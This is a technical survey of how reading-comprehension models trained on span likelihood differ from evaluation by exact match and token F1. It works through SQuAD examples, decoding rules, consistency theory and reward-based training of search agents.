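# Likelihood training versus exact match and F1 in reading-comprehension models

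## How reading-comprehension models are trained and scored

In extractive question answering, a model answers a question by selecting a span, a stretch of consecutive words, from a given passage. *Neural Machine Reading Comprehension* (Liu, Zhang and colleagues, 2019) lists this task, span extraction, as one of four kinds of machine reading comprehension, alongside filling a gap in a text, multiple choice and free answering. It describes span extraction as a compromise, since such datasets are fairly easy to build and score but real questions often need answers that no single span supplies.

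Most developers of these models use likelihood training, which adjusts the model to raise the log-probability of one answer position that a person marked. They then score the model by comparing the words of its answer with those of one or more reference answers. Because training depends on the answer's position and scoring depends on its words, the two can disagree. Since 2017, some researchers have tried to remove this disagreement by training on the score itself.

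### SQuAD

Much of this work uses the Stanford Question Answering Dataset (SQuAD), which Rajpurkar, Zhang and colleagues (2016) built from 536 English Wikipedia articles. They split the articles into 23,215 paragraphs and paid crowdworkers to write up to five questions on each. The workers also highlighted the shortest span of the paragraph that answered each question. For a paragraph on precipitation, the answer to "What causes precipitation to fall?" is the single word "gravity", while the answer to a question about where droplets meet ice crystals is "within a cloud". The dataset contains 107,785 question-answer pairs. Rajpurkar and colleagues chose spans partly because they are easier to evaluate than free-form answers.

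Rajpurkar and colleagues collected one answer for each training question. For the development and test questions, which researchers use to measure a finished model, they collected at least two more from other workers, who saw the question and the paragraph and marked the shortest span that answered the question. A model therefore learns from one person's choice of where an answer starts and ends, but the scorer accepts any of about three.

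The running example is a sample record in the SQuAD format, hosted by the AI platform company Hugging Face. The passage describes Super Bowl 50 and includes the words "champion Denver Broncos defeated the National Football Conference (NFC) champion Carolina Panthers". The question is "Which NFL team represented the AFC at Super Bowl 50?", and all three reference answers are "Denver Broncos". Each reference gives the text of the answer and the character offset where it begins in the passage. Likelihood training needs the offset, whereas exact match and F1 use only the text.

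### The start-and-end model

A passage of $T$ words contains $T(T+1)/2$ spans, so a 120-word paragraph has 7,260 candidate answers. Wang and Jiang (2016), in *Machine Comprehension Using Match-LSTM and Answer Pointer*, proposed two ways to avoid treating each span as a separate class. Their "sequence" model selected the answer's words one at a time, and these might not be adjacent in the passage. Their "boundary" model predicted a start and an end position and took the span between them as the answer. Later models mostly followed the boundary design.

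Seo, Kembhavi and colleagues (2016), in *Bi-Directional Attention Flow for Machine Comprehension*, give the standard form of it. A neural network processes the passage and the question together and computes two numbers for every passage word $i$: a start score $u_i$ and an end score $v_i$. A softmax, which exponentiates the scores and divides by their sum, turns each set of scores into a probability distribution over the passage:

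$$p^{\text{start}}_i = \frac{e^{u_i}}{\sum_{k=1}^{T} e^{u_k}}, \qquad p^{\text{end}}_j = \frac{e^{v_j}}{\sum_{k=1}^{T} e^{v_k}}.$$

The probability of the span from word $i$ to word $j$ is the product of the two:

$$P(i,j) = p^{\text{start}}_i \; p^{\text{end}}_j .$$

For the 120-word paragraph the network now has 240 outputs to fit instead of 7,260.

Let $(s_n, e_n)$ be the marked start and end for training question $n$, out of $N$ questions. The training loss is the average negative log-probability of the marked positions, also known as the cross-entropy:

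$$L(\theta) = -\frac{1}{N}\sum_{n=1}^{N}\left[\log p^{\text{start}}_{s_n} + \log p^{\text{end}}_{e_n}\right],$$

where $\theta$ stands for the model's adjustable parameters. Since the logarithm of a product is a sum of logarithms, each bracket equals $\log P(s_n, e_n)$, and minimising the loss is the same thing as maximising the likelihood of the marked spans. Suppose the model gives "Denver" a start probability of 0.6 and "Broncos" an end probability of 0.9. The marked span then has probability 0.54, and this question's contribution to the loss is $-\ln 0.54 \approx 0.62$. No other probability appears in the calculation.

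At test time, the program searches for the span with the largest product $p^{\text{start}}_i\,p^{\text{end}}_j$ among those where the end does not precede the start. It can do this in one pass over the passage by considering each word as a possible end and keeping track of the best start so far. Many systems also limit the span's length. Wang and Jiang searched spans of at most 15 tokens (a token is a word or a piece of one).

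Later models, including large pretrained networks, kept the same output layer. *QANet* (2018), which replaced recurrent layers with convolution and attention, uses the same product of start and end probabilities and the same loss. *BERT* (2018), a general language network pretrained on unlabelled text, adds only two vectors for SQuAD, one for starts and one for ends. It scores a span by adding a start score and an end score. This ranks spans exactly as the product of probabilities does, because the softmax denominators are the same for every span in a passage.

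Multiplying the two probabilities assumes that the end of an answer is independent of its start, given the passage and the question. Fajcik, Jon and Smrz (2020), in *Rethinking the Objectives of Extractive Question Answering*, call the objective based on this assumption the field's default and show how it can fail. In their example, the passage mentions both atomic bombs dropped on Japan, and the model must name the one dropped on Hiroshima. A BERT model put high probability on the boundaries of both "little boy" and "fat man". Its top-ranked answer, with a probability of 33.3%, ran from the start of "little boy" to the end of "fat man". The correct answer, "little boy", came second with 32.15%.

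Some models instead condition the end on the start, as Wang and Jiang's boundary model did in training. *Learning Recurrent Span Representations for Extractive Question Answering* (2016) uses a single softmax over all candidate spans, which removes the assumption that the start and end are independent. These designs change how a model can distribute its probability, but the loss is still the negative log-probability of the one marked span.

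Developers sometimes use the metric to tune a system after training. SQuAD 2.0, a later version of the dataset, adds questions that the passage does not answer, and the BERT system abstains unless its best span outscores the no-answer option by some threshold. Its developers chose that threshold to maximise F1 on the development set, but the network's weights still come from the likelihood loss.

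### Exact match and token F1

Rajpurkar and colleagues scored answers with two metrics, exact match (EM) and token F1. Hugging Face's *compute score*, a copy of the official evaluation script for SQuAD 1.1, gives the precise rules. The script first normalises both the model's answer and the reference by converting them to lower case, deleting punctuation and the articles "a", "an" and "the", and collapsing extra spaces. It doesn't replace punctuation with a space, so "gun-type" becomes "guntype".

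Write $\tilde a$ for the normalised answer, $\tilde r$ for a normalised reference and $R$ for the set of references to a question. Exact match is all or nothing:

$$\text{EM}(a, R) = \max_{r \in R} \mathbf{1}\left[\tilde a = \tilde r\right],$$

where $\mathbf{1}[\cdot]$ is 1 if the statement in brackets is true and 0 otherwise.

Token F1 gives partial credit for shared words. Let $c$ be the number of words that the answer and the reference have in common, counting a repeated word as often as it occurs in both, and let $|\tilde a|$ and $|\tilde r|$ be their lengths in words. Precision is the share of the answer's words that belong to the reference, and recall is the share of the reference's words that the answer contains. F1 is their harmonic mean:

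$$\text{precision} = \frac{c}{|\tilde a|}, \qquad \text{recall} = \frac{c}{|\tilde r|}, \qquad \text{F1} = \frac{2 \cdot \text{precision} \cdot \text{recall}}{\text{precision} + \text{recall}} = \frac{2c}{|\tilde a| + |\tilde r|}.$$

F1 is 0 if the predicted answer and the reference answer share no words. Word order doesn't affect F1. If a question has several reference answers, the script computes F1 against each and keeps the highest value. It then averages over all questions and multiplies by 100. A question the model leaves out counts as 0.

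Take the reference "Denver Broncos" and suppose the model selects "champion Denver Broncos". Two of the three selected words are in the reference, so precision is 2/3. Both reference words are in the answer, so recall is 1. F1 is $2 \cdot \tfrac{2}{3} / (\tfrac{2}{3} + 1) = 0.8$, and exact match is 0. The same arithmetic gives the scores for some other spans of the passage:

| Answer | Precision | Recall | F1 | EM |
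|---|---|---|---|---|
| Denver Broncos | 1 | 1 | 1 | 1 |
| champion Denver Broncos | 2/3 | 1 | 0.80 | 0 |
| Broncos | 1 | 1/2 | 0.67 | 0 |
| American Football Conference (AFC) champion Denver Broncos | 2/7 | 1 | 0.44 | 0 |
| Carolina Panthers | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 |

Extra reference answers make scoring more lenient where people disagree about where an answer starts and ends. Rajpurkar and colleagues mention a question for which one person marked "monsoon trough" and another "movement of the monsoon trough". The shorter answer has an F1 of 0.67 and an exact match of 0 when the longer one is the only reference, but it scores 1 on both metrics when both are references.

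### Two gaps

The loss-metric gap is the difference between what the training loss rewards and what the evaluation metric rewards. Two models can have the same loss but different F1 scores. For example, if the labelled answer is "Denver Broncos" and both models give "Denver" a start probability of 0.4 and "Broncos" an end probability of 0.4, each has a loss of $-\ln 0.16 \approx 1.83$. If the first model gives 0.5 to "champion" as the start and 0.5 to "defeated" as the end, its best span is "champion Denver Broncos defeated", with an F1 of 0.67. If the second gives 0.5 to "Carolina" as the start and 0.5 to "Panthers" as the end, it answers with the wrong team and its F1 is 0. Xiong, Zhong and Socher (2017), in *DCN+*, describe this as a disconnect between optimisation tied to the position of one labelled span and evaluation based on the answer's text.

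The metric-quality gap is the difference between what the metric rewards and what people judge to be a correct or useful answer. Xiong and colleagues give an example in which the question asks which team ranks among the greatest in NBA history and the reference is "the Golden State Warriors team of 2017". They also count "Warriors" as correct, but its exact match is 0 and its F1 is 2/7, or about 0.29. The metrics can also score an answer too high. The scoring script lower-cases the text and then deletes the article "a", so "vitamin A" becomes "vitamin", and a model that answers only "vitamin" would get full marks. People don't get perfect scores either. When Rajpurkar and colleagues scored one person's test-set answers against other people's, exact match was 77.0% and F1 was 86.8%, and most of the mismatches came from non-essential words.

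Training directly on F1 addresses the mismatch between the training loss and the evaluation metric, but it gives the model no information about answer quality beyond what F1 measures. A higher F1 after such training is therefore not by itself evidence of better answers.

### From benchmark score to reward

Exact match and F1 were designed for earlier models, but developers now use them to train search agents, which are language models that issue search queries, read the results and then write an answer. The agent writes its answer freely, so there are no start and end positions to label, but a program can still compare the answer's text with a reference. The score from that comparison can be used as the reward in expected-reward training, which adjusts a model to raise the average score of the answers it samples.

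*Search-R1* (2025) rewards an exact match between the agent's final answer and the reference, and gives no reward for intermediate steps. *ReSearch* (2025) bases its reward on token F1 and a check that the output follows the required format. *Reinforcement Learning with Verifiable Rewards for Small Search Agents* (Jayadas, Plaat and colleagues, 2026) compares rewards built from both metrics, and normalises answers in the SQuAD manner before scoring them. In *Reinforcement Learning with Decomposed Subtasks* (2026), an exact match earns 1, and any other answer earns its F1 if that is at least 0.3 and 0 otherwise. Under that rule, "champion Denver Broncos" would earn 0.8. *SEEDS* (2026) uses exact match as the outcome reward and adds a separate term for which documents the agent chooses to open.

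## Analysis: what the likelihood loss leaves out

### The gradient on an unlabelled word

Take a question whose labelled answer runs from word $s$ to word $e$. Written in terms of the start scores $u$ and end scores $v$, its likelihood loss is

$$\ell = -u_s + \log\sum_{k} e^{u_k} \;-\; v_e + \log\sum_{k} e^{v_k}.$$

The derivative with respect to the start score of any word $j$ is

$$\frac{\partial \ell}{\partial u_j} = p^{\text{start}}_j - \mathbf{1}[j = s],$$

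and the end scores follow the same formula. At the labelled start the gradient is $p^{\text{start}}_s - 1$, which is negative, so a step of gradient descent raises that score. At every other word the gradient is simply $p^{\text{start}}_j$, so the step lowers the score in proportion to the probability that the model currently gives the word. Neither exact match nor F1 enters the formula. If two wrong starts have the same probability, they get the same gradient, even if one begins a nearly perfect answer and the other begins nonsense.

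Suppose that in the Super Bowl passage the model gives "Denver" a start probability of 0.6, "champion" 0.3 and "Carolina" 0.1. The gradients are −0.4, 0.3 and 0.1. Training therefore pushes "champion" down three times as hard as "Carolina", even though "champion" begins an answer with an F1 of 0.8 and "Carolina" begins one with an F1 of 0.

### The same words in another place

The mismatch is largest when the answer's text occurs more than once. Fajcik and colleagues give a SQuAD passage in which Death Wish Coffee had a commercial aired for free after a contest run by QuickBooks, and the next sentence repeats the name "Death Wish Coffee". The question asks which company won the free advertisement. Either mention scores an exact match of 1, but the label marks only one.

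If a model splits its start probability and its end probability equally between the two mentions, the labelled span has probability 0.25 and the loss is $-\ln 0.25 \approx 1.39$. The loss would be the same if the other half of each probability went to the wrong company. Multiplying the start and end probabilities also gives 0.25 to the span that runs from the first mention to the end of the second. A BERT model in Fajcik and colleagues' experiments returned that span as its answer, which has 16 words after normalisation and an F1 of 0.32. Marginal likelihood, which adds the probabilities of all matching spans before taking the logarithm, removes the penalty on the second mention.

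Penalising a repeated answer string can be reasonable, though. *Probabilistic Assumptions Matter* (Cheng, Chang and colleagues, 2020) shows a trivia question whose answer, "Joan Rivers", occurs three times in the document, but only two mentions support the answer. Exact match is 1 for all three. A label on a supporting mention indicates where the evidence is, which the string alone does not.

### Overlapping spans and the Warriors example

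Partial overlap is the commoner case. In the basketball example from Xiong and colleagues, the reference is "the Golden State Warriors team of 2017" and the last word of the passage is "history". They argue that under cross-entropy "Warriors" is no better than "history". The reference has six words after normalisation, which removes "the", and the scores of some candidate spans are as follows:

| Span | Labelled start? | Labelled end? | F1 | EM |
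|---|---|---|---|---|
| the Golden State Warriors team of 2017 | yes | yes | 1 | 1 |
| Golden State Warriors team of 2017 | no | yes | 1 | 1 |
| the Golden State Warriors | yes | no | 2/3 | 0 |
| Golden State Warriors | no | no | 2/3 | 0 |
| team of 2017 | no | yes | 2/3 | 0 |
| Warriors | no | no | 2/7 | 0 |
| 2017 | no | yes | 2/7 | 0 |
| history | no | no | 0 | 0 |

Xiong and colleagues' claim is right for "Warriors" and "history", which share no boundary with the label. It needs qualifying for spans that do share one, because the loss has a separate term for each boundary. If a model puts 0.9 of its start probability on "the" and 0.9 of its end probability on "Warriors", leaving 0.1 for "2017", its loss is $-\ln 0.9 - \ln 0.1 \approx 2.41$. If it puts 0.9 on "Warriors" for both boundaries and 0.1 on each labelled position, the loss is 4.61. The loss is the same with "history" in place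 of "Warriors" in the second case.

This credit depends on matching the label's start or end, not on how many words overlap. The scoring script treats "Golden State Warriors" and "the Golden State Warriors" as the same answer, but if the label includes "the", only the second gets credit for its start. A model with a single softmax over all spans, like the one in *Learning Recurrent Span Representations for Extractive Question Answering*, gives no such credit, because the gradient of the loss with respect to any unlabelled span's score is that span's probability.

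F1 only partly fixes this problem. "Warriors", which Xiong and colleagues accept as correct, scores no higher than "2017", which doesn't answer the question, and "team of 2017" scores higher than either. A model trained on F1 would learn to prefer "Warriors" to "history", but also "team of 2017" to "Warriors".

### The case for keeping the loss

The gradient looks less damaging when averaged over annotators. If a fraction $q_j$ of them would start the answer at word $j$, the average gradient on $u_j$ is $p^{\text{start}}_j - q_j$, which is zero when the model's probabilities equal the annotators' frequencies. Training lowers the score of "champion" on records where the annotator started at "Denver" and raises it where the annotator started at "champion". Log loss is strictly proper, and Lukasik, Narasimhan and colleagues (2024) point out in *Regression-aware Inference with LLMs* that its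 minimiser, when nothing restricts the model, is the true conditional distribution of the labels.

Decision theory then offers an objection to changing the loss. A model that has learned the true distribution already contains everything needed to maximise any metric, and it only needs the right rule for turning probabilities into an answer. For exact match with one reference, the right rule is to return the most probable answer. For F1 it is to return the answer with the highest expected F1,

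$$\hat a = \arg\max_{a} \sum_{r} P(r)\,\text{F1}(a, r),$$

where $P(r)$ is the probability that an annotator's reference is $r$.

The two rules can disagree. Suppose 40% of annotators would answer the Super Bowl question with "Broncos", 30% with "Denver Broncos" and 30% with "champion Denver Broncos", and that the scorer draws one reference at random:

| Answer | Probability (expected EM) | Expected F1 |
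|---|---|---|
| Broncos | 0.40 | 0.750 |
| Denver Broncos | 0.30 | 0.807 |
| champion Denver Broncos | 0.30 | 0.740 |

"Broncos" is best for exact match, and "Denver Broncos" is best for F1 because it overlaps heavily with both alternatives. All three answers end at the same word, so the start-and-end model can represent this distribution exactly. Once it does, likelihood training can't improve it further. The usual program loses 0.057 F1 because it returns the most probable span.

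The difference shrinks because SQuAD has several reference answers per question. If the scorer draws three references independently and keeps the best match, the expected F1 scores of the three answers become 0.924, 0.923 and 0.912. "Broncos" is then marginally the best answer on both metrics.

Waegeman, Dembczyński and colleagues (2013), in *On the Bayes-optimality of F-measure Maximizers*, study how to maximize expected F1 when answers are strings of zeros and ones, which could mark each passage word as inside or outside the answer. They prove that choosing the most probable string is not consistent for F1 and can have high regret (the expected F1 lost relative to the best choice). Including each word that is more likely inside the answer than outside it can have regret as high as 0.5. They also give an algorithm that finds the best answer for any distribution, using a number of parameters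 that grows with the square of the string's length. No method was clearly best in their experiments, which they expected because the exact method has more parameters to estimate than the approximate ones.

### Minimum Bayes risk decoding

Researchers in machine translation call this kind of rule minimum Bayes risk decoding. In *It's MBR All the Way Down*, Bertsch, Xie and colleagues (2023) define it as choosing the candidate output with the lowest expected error instead of the most probable one. They report that it reliably adds several points across many tasks and metrics without further training, but requires more computation when the model runs.

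Ideally, the expectation would be over the distribution of references that people would write. Nobody knows that distribution, so the method uses the model's own probabilities instead, as *Hyperparameter-Free Approach for Faster Minimum Bayes Risk Decoding* (2024) explains. The quality of the decision therefore depends on how well the model estimates the way people answer.

A span-extracting reader can compute the expectation directly because it assigns a probability to every span. Comparing all 7,260 spans of a 120-word paragraph takes about 53 million F1 calculations, but comparing only the 20 most probable takes 400. A language model can't list every possible string. The usual workaround, described in *Uncertainty-Aware Decoding with Minimum Bayes Risk* (2025), is to estimate the expected score from samples and search a limited set of candidates. *Task-Awareness Improves LLM Generations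 and Uncertainty* (2026) notes that searching sampled texts cannot do better than the best sample, and instead computes the optimal response directly for tasks whose answers have a suitable structure.

Lukasik and colleagues tested the F1 rule on question answering. In their example, a model answers the question "What is the hottest month in the year" with probabilities of 0.25 for "July", 0.23 for "July 2023", 0.24 for "Month of July" and 0.28 for "May". "May" is the most probable answer, with an expected F1 of 0.28, but "July" has an expected F1 of 0.52. Because the probability of July is split across three wordings, the rule picks "July" over "May", which changes the content of the answer as well as its boundaries.

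For the experiment they used TriviaQA, a dataset of trivia questions, and three sizes of PaLM-2, a Google language model, with no training on the task. They sampled answers from each model and chose the candidate with the highest average F1 against the samples. They tried three temperatures (a setting that controls how varied the samples are), with and without weighting the samples by probability. The table gives the best F1 for each method across those settings, alongside greedy decoding, which takes the most probable token at every step:

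| Model size | Greedy | Most probable sample | Highest expected F1 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Smallest | 0.314 | 0.300 | 0.326 |
| Middle | 0.620 | 0.658 | 0.678 |
| Largest | 0.886 | 0.888 | 0.888 |

Choosing the best setting after seeing the results inflates the scores of both sampling methods. Even so, the gain over the better of the other two methods is at most 2 points, and the largest model gains nothing. Lukasik and colleagues attribute the largest model's lack of gain to its low entropy. When one answer has nearly all the probability, both rules choose it. The same would hold for a span-extracting reader that assigns nearly all the probability to one span.

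Some of the gain may also reflect little improvement in the answers. The candidate set included pairs of sampled answers joined together, which raise recall and lower precision. If a question asks for one month, a reader might not consider an answer that gives two months better. Adding these pairs raised F1 from 0.295 to 0.302 for the smallest model and from 0.670 to 0.678 for the middle one.

### When log loss is enough for exact match

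A training loss that stands in for the metric is called a surrogate. It is consistent if minimizing it also optimizes the metric. One way to check this is with the calibration function. *On Structured Prediction Theory with Calibrated Convex Surrogate Losses* (2017) defines this function as the smallest excess surrogate loss a model can have while its task loss exceeds the optimum by at least $\varepsilon$. If that value is above zero for every positive $\varepsilon$, a model can't minimize the surrogate and still do badly on the task.

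Log loss is consistent with exact match under some conditions, meaning that minimizing it also gives the best expected exact match. Corro (2023), in *On the inconsistency of separable losses for structured prediction*, gives the argument for outputs with several parts. At the minimum of the full log loss, the softmax probability of each complete output equals its true probability. Because the exponential function is increasing, the highest-scoring output is also the most probable one. The argument requires a model flexible enough to represent the true distribution, and it applies only to exact match, for which the most probable output is the right choice. For other task losses, *Structured Prediction with Projection Oracles* (2019) notes that log-likelihood losses are generally not consistent with most-probable decoding, and cites work that pairs them with a decoding rule built for the task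 loss.

Corro's main result is that training each part of an output separately can lead to the wrong output, even with infinite data. He proves this for two losses, used for tagging names in a sentence and for parsing its grammar. In his tagging example, the most probable tag sequence for a two-word sentence has probability 0.3. Training on each word separately gives the correct tag probabilities for each word, but multiplying them gives a higher score to a sequence whose true probability is only 0.2.

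Corro does not cover question answering, but a similar example applies there because the usual loss also splits the output into parts, a start and an end. Suppose 40% of annotators mark "Warriors", 30% mark "Golden State Warriors team" and 30% mark "Golden State Warriors team of 2017". A perfectly trained model gives "Golden" a start probability of 0.6 and "Warriors" an end probability of 0.4. Its top span is therefore "Golden State Warriors", which no annotator marked, with a product of 0.24, compared with 0.16 for "Warriors". Predicting this span instead of "Warriors" lowers expected exact match from 0.4 to 0 but raises expected F1 from 0.61 to 0.66, because the compromise overlaps with every reference.

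Fajcik and colleagues' experiments show some of the same pattern. They compared the independent loss with a single softmax over all spans, using BERT and averaging ten training runs:

| Dataset | Independent (EM / F1) | Single softmax (EM / F1) |
|---|---|---|
| SQuAD 1.1 | 81.31 / 88.65 | 81.33 / 88.13 |
| SQuAD 2.0 | 73.89 / 76.74 | 72.66 / 75.04 |
| NewsQA | 52.39 / 67.17 | 52.73 / 66.41 |
| Natural Questions | 65.66 / 78.20 | 67.75 / 78.70 |

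On SQuAD 1.1 and NewsQA, a dataset built from news articles, exact match rises slightly while F1 falls. Training on both losses together raised SQuAD 1.1 exact match to 81.83, but F1 was still slightly lower than with the independent loss. Fajcik and colleagues suggest that independent models in effect overfit to F1 by selecting long spans that contain several possible answers. They also warn that the gain on Natural Questions, which uses real Google queries, may be exaggerated because its scoring accepts any one part of a multi-part answer. The theoretical flaw is therefore real, but on SQuAD it lowers exact match by less than a point.

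Consistency for exact match also requires the model to choose the most probable string, because the metric compares strings. A string's probability is the sum of the probabilities of all spans with the same normalised text. If "Death Wish Coffee" occurs twice with a probability of 0.3 each time and "QuickBooks" occurs once with 0.4, the most probable span is "QuickBooks", but the most probable string is "Death Wish Coffee", with a total of 0.6.

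Cheng and colleagues measured the effect of this sum on models trained with several versions of marginal likelihood. On TriviaQA, summing over matching spans instead of taking the best one raised exact match in every version they compared, by 0.2 points for the strongest single-objective model and by 10.2 for the weakest. On NarrativeQA, a dataset of questions about stories, summing could lower the word-overlap score, which fell from 59.2 to 57.8 for one model. Cheng and colleagues explain that correct answers often recur in the document in TriviaQA but seldom do in NarrativeQA, where the sum may therefore favour frequent but irrelevant strings.

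Adding up the probabilities of identical answer strings makes little difference on SQuAD. When Fajcik and colleagues did this among the top 100 answers, exact match rose from 81.31 to 81.38 for the independent BERT model and fell from 81.83 to 81.65 for the model trained on both losses.

### Finite data, limited models and single labels

These guarantees describe a model at the exact minimum of its expected loss, and real training stops short of that. *Cross-Entropy Loss Functions* (2023) bounds the resulting increase in error for ordinary classification. If a model's log loss is within $\epsilon$ of the best in its model class, its error rate is within a constant times $\sqrt{\epsilon}$ of the best, apart from a correction discussed below. Cutting the bound on the excess error tenfold therefore requires cutting the excess loss a hundredfold. SQuAD's training questions also have one labelled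 answer each, so a model can estimate how annotators would divide on a question only by generalising from other questions.

The correction is the minimisability gap, which is the lowest average loss that any one model in the class can reach, minus the average of the lowest losses reachable on each input separately. The general bound in *Fundamental Novel Consistency Theory* (2025) includes one gap for the training loss and another for the error rate. The gap is generally above zero for a restricted class of models, and a low log loss then no longer guarantees a low error rate.

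*Contrasting Cost-Agnostic and Cost-Sensitive Losses under Limited Model Capacity via H-Consistency* (Finocchiaro, Shah and Tambe, 2025) shows how a limited model can fail, using a classifier with two input features and different costs for false positives and false negatives. The best decision boundary is a straight line whose slope depends on the costs. The best linear model under cross-entropy has a vertical boundary whatever the costs are, and changing its decision threshold moves the line sideways without tilting it. Training with a loss weighted by the costs gives the right slope. The linear model has enough capacity to make the right decisions but not enough to represent the probabilities, which cross-entropy trains it to fit.

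This is the best theoretical reason to train on the metric, but it is less clear how far it applies to reading comprehension. Finocchiaro and colleagues found the gap on standard classification datasets mainly with very simple models, and they agree that the two approaches are equivalent when data and capacity are unlimited. BERT is not a simple model, but its start-and-end output layer has limited capacity because it can't represent every distribution over spans. Finocchiaro and colleagues also note that the general-purpose loss has the advantage of letting developers adapt one set of probabilities to many decisions.

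Cheng and Duchi (2025), in *Some Robustness Properties of Label Cleaning*, study linear classifiers trained on noisy labels in cases where some linear classifier is optimal. They prove that, for common convex losses and some data distributions, training with one noisy label per example yields a classifier almost at right angles to the best one. Training on the majority vote of several labelers instead converges to the best classifier as the number of labels grows.

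Their generalised vote picks the label with the lowest total task loss against the collected labels. Applied to F1, it would pick the answer that overlaps best with the other annotators' answers. If ten people answered the Super Bowl question in the proportions above, the vote would choose "Denver Broncos". A model that learned this label by ordinary likelihood training would then return the answer with the highest expected F1 without any special decoding. This repair changes only the training data, but SQuAD's creators would have had to collect several answers to each training question.

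*Optimizing F-Measures* (Ye, Chai and colleagues, 2012) compares two strategies: training a classifier for the best F1, and fitting a probabilistic model, then choosing the labels with the highest expected F1. Its results suggest that the two are equivalent when the models are accurate and the training and test sets are large. In its experiments, training for F1 worked better when the model was wrong. With a good model, the probabilistic approach did better on rare classes and in one common case where the test data differed from the training data. The paper computes F1 for a classifier over a whole test set, not over the words of a single answer, so the comparison applies to reading comprehension only by analogy.

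## Analysis: what training on the expected score changes

Expected-reward training puts the metric into the training objective. For each question, the model gives every possible answer $a$ a probability $P_\theta(a)$, and the scorer gives it a reward $R(a)$, such as its exact match or F1 against the reference. The expected reward is then

$$J(\theta) = \sum_a P_\theta(a)\,R(a).$$

F1 changes in jumps as the words of an answer change, so it has no useful gradient. The expected reward has one because each answer's score is fixed and the parameters affect only the answers' probabilities, which change smoothly.

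### The policy gradient

Differentiating the sum gives $\nabla J = \sum_a R(a)\,\nabla P_\theta(a)$. A language model has far too many possible answers to list, but the identity $\nabla P = P\,\nabla \log P$ turns the sum into an average over the model's own answers:

$$\nabla J = \sum_a P_\theta(a)\,R(a)\,\nabla \log P_\theta(a) = \mathbb{E}_{a \sim P_\theta}\left[R(a)\,\nabla \log P_\theta(a)\right].$$

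A program can estimate this average by sampling a few answers, scoring them and averaging the terms in the brackets. This is the REINFORCE estimator, which Ronald Williams published in 1992. Each sampled answer gets the update that likelihood training would give if that answer were the label, multiplied by the answer's score.

The estimate is noisy. If the program samples only "champion Denver Broncos", with an F1 of 0.8, the update raises the probability of that answer even when the model usually does better. Subtracting a baseline $c$ from every reward reduces the noise. It leaves the average gradient unchanged, provided that $c$ does not depend on the sampled answer, because

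$$\sum_a P_\theta(a)\,c\,\nabla\log P_\theta(a) = c\,\nabla \sum_a P_\theta(a) = c\,\nabla 1 = 0.$$

With a baseline of 0.9, training on the same sample would lower the probability of "champion Denver Broncos". Some systems use the score of the model's own top answer as the baseline, and others use the average score of a group of answers sampled for the same question.

### The gradient on a span

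For a reader with one softmax over all spans, the gradient has a simple form. Let $g_z$ be the score of span $z$ and $p_z$ its probability. Raising $g_z$ raises $p_z$ at the rate $p_z(1-p_z)$ and lowers every other probability $p_k$ at the rate $p_k p_z$. Weighting these changes by the rewards gives

$$\frac{\partial J}{\partial g_z} = p_z\left(R_z - \bar R\right), \qquad \bar R = \sum_k p_k R_k .$$

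Training on the expected score therefore raises a span's logit if the span scores above the model's current average and lowers it if the span scores below. The gradient of the log-likelihood with respect to the same logit is $\mathbf{1}[z = y] - p_z$, where $y$ is the labelled span.

Suppose that the model divides its probability among three spans of the Super Bowl passage. A positive number in the last three columns means that training raises the span's score:

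| Span | Probability | F1 | Log-likelihood | Expected EM | Expected F1 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Denver Broncos | 0.3 | 1 | +0.70 | +0.21 | +0.09 |
| champion Denver Broncos | 0.5 | 0.8 | −0.50 | −0.15 | +0.05 |
| Carolina Panthers | 0.2 | 0 | −0.20 | −0.06 | −0.14 |

Likelihood training again lowers the near miss, "champion Denver Broncos", more than it lowers the wrong team, and expected exact match does the same on a smaller scale. Expected F1 raises the near miss and lowers the wrong team, which is the fix Xiong and colleagues wanted. However, it raises the near miss only while the model's average F1 is below 0.8. Above that, it lowers the near miss too.

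The expected reward still differs slightly from the benchmark score because it averages over sampled answers, while the benchmark evaluates only the most probable one. In this example, the expected F1 is 0.70, but the most probable span has an F1 of 0.80. The difference disappears as the model concentrates its probability on one answer.

### Why reward training starts slowly

Suppose the right span has a probability of 0.01 and the reward is exact match. The expected-reward gradient on its score is $0.01 \times (1 - 0.01) = 0.0099$, compared with 0.99 for the log-likelihood. Using F1 as the reward doesn't help with this span, because for any reward between 0 and 1 the gradient on a span's score is at most the span's probability. But F1's partial credit does let the model learn from overlapping spans while the right span's probability is still low.

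A higher learning rate would not compensate for the small gradient on the hard question, because other questions have much larger gradients. On a question where the right span has a probability of 0.5, the exact-match gradient is 0.25, about 25 times as large as on the hard question. The log-likelihood gradient is 0.5, about half as large as on the hard question. Reward training therefore learns mostly from questions where the model already gives the right span a moderate probability.

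Sampling makes the start of training harder still. If the right answer has a probability of 0.01, 16 samples all miss it 85% of the time. When they do, an exact-match reward gives an update of zero. *Policy Shaping and Generalized Update Equations for Semantic Parsing from Denotations* (Misra, Chang and colleagues, 2018) describes the same problem for models that translate questions into database queries. In a large search space, the model may never sample a correct query, which greatly slows learning.

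Lin and Ie (2026), in *How Fast Should a Model Commit to Supervision?*, work out how long the slow start lasts. They follow the probability $p$ of the right answer to one question under continuous gradient ascent. If the squared length of $\nabla \log p$ stays near a constant $s^2$, then

$$\frac{dp}{dt} = s^2 p^2 \;\text{ for expected exact match}, \qquad \frac{dp}{dt} = s^2 p \;\text{ for log-likelihood}.$$

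The time to get from $p_0$ to a fixed level such as one half grows as $1/p_0$ in the first case and as $\log(1/p_0)$ in the second. With $s = 1$ and $p_0 = 0.01$, the times to reach one half are 98 and 3.9. If the probability is spread evenly over the spans of a 120-word paragraph, $p_0 = 1/7{,}260$ and the times are 7,258 and 8.2.

Their experiments used exact match as the training reward on FinQA, a dataset of financial questions, and on HotPotQA and MuSiQue, whose questions need facts from several passages. A small Qwen 3 model without task prompts started with an estimated success probability $p$ of at most $10^{-8}$ on every question in the first training batch. With a standard reward method, the model failed to start learning. Multiplying each question's gradient by $p^{-q}$, where $q$ ranges from 0 (expected reward) to 1 (log-likelihood), let the model start learning once $q$ was high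 enough.

The slow start helps when labels are wrong. The model usually gives a mislabelled answer a low probability, so likelihood training changes the model a lot to fit it, while reward training hardly changes the model. When Lin and Ie corrupted 20% of the FinQA labels, the model lost 6 to 7 points with $q = 1$ and less than one with $q = 0.75$. They use the slow start and this resistance to wrong labels to explain why developers usually train on likelihood first and on reward afterwards. The likelihood stage gets the model away from very low probabilities, and the reward stage stops it from fitting the remaining label errors. Mixing the two losses serves a similar purpose, because the likelihood term keeps a strong gradient on questions that the model nearly always gets wrong.

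### Summing expected F1 exactly

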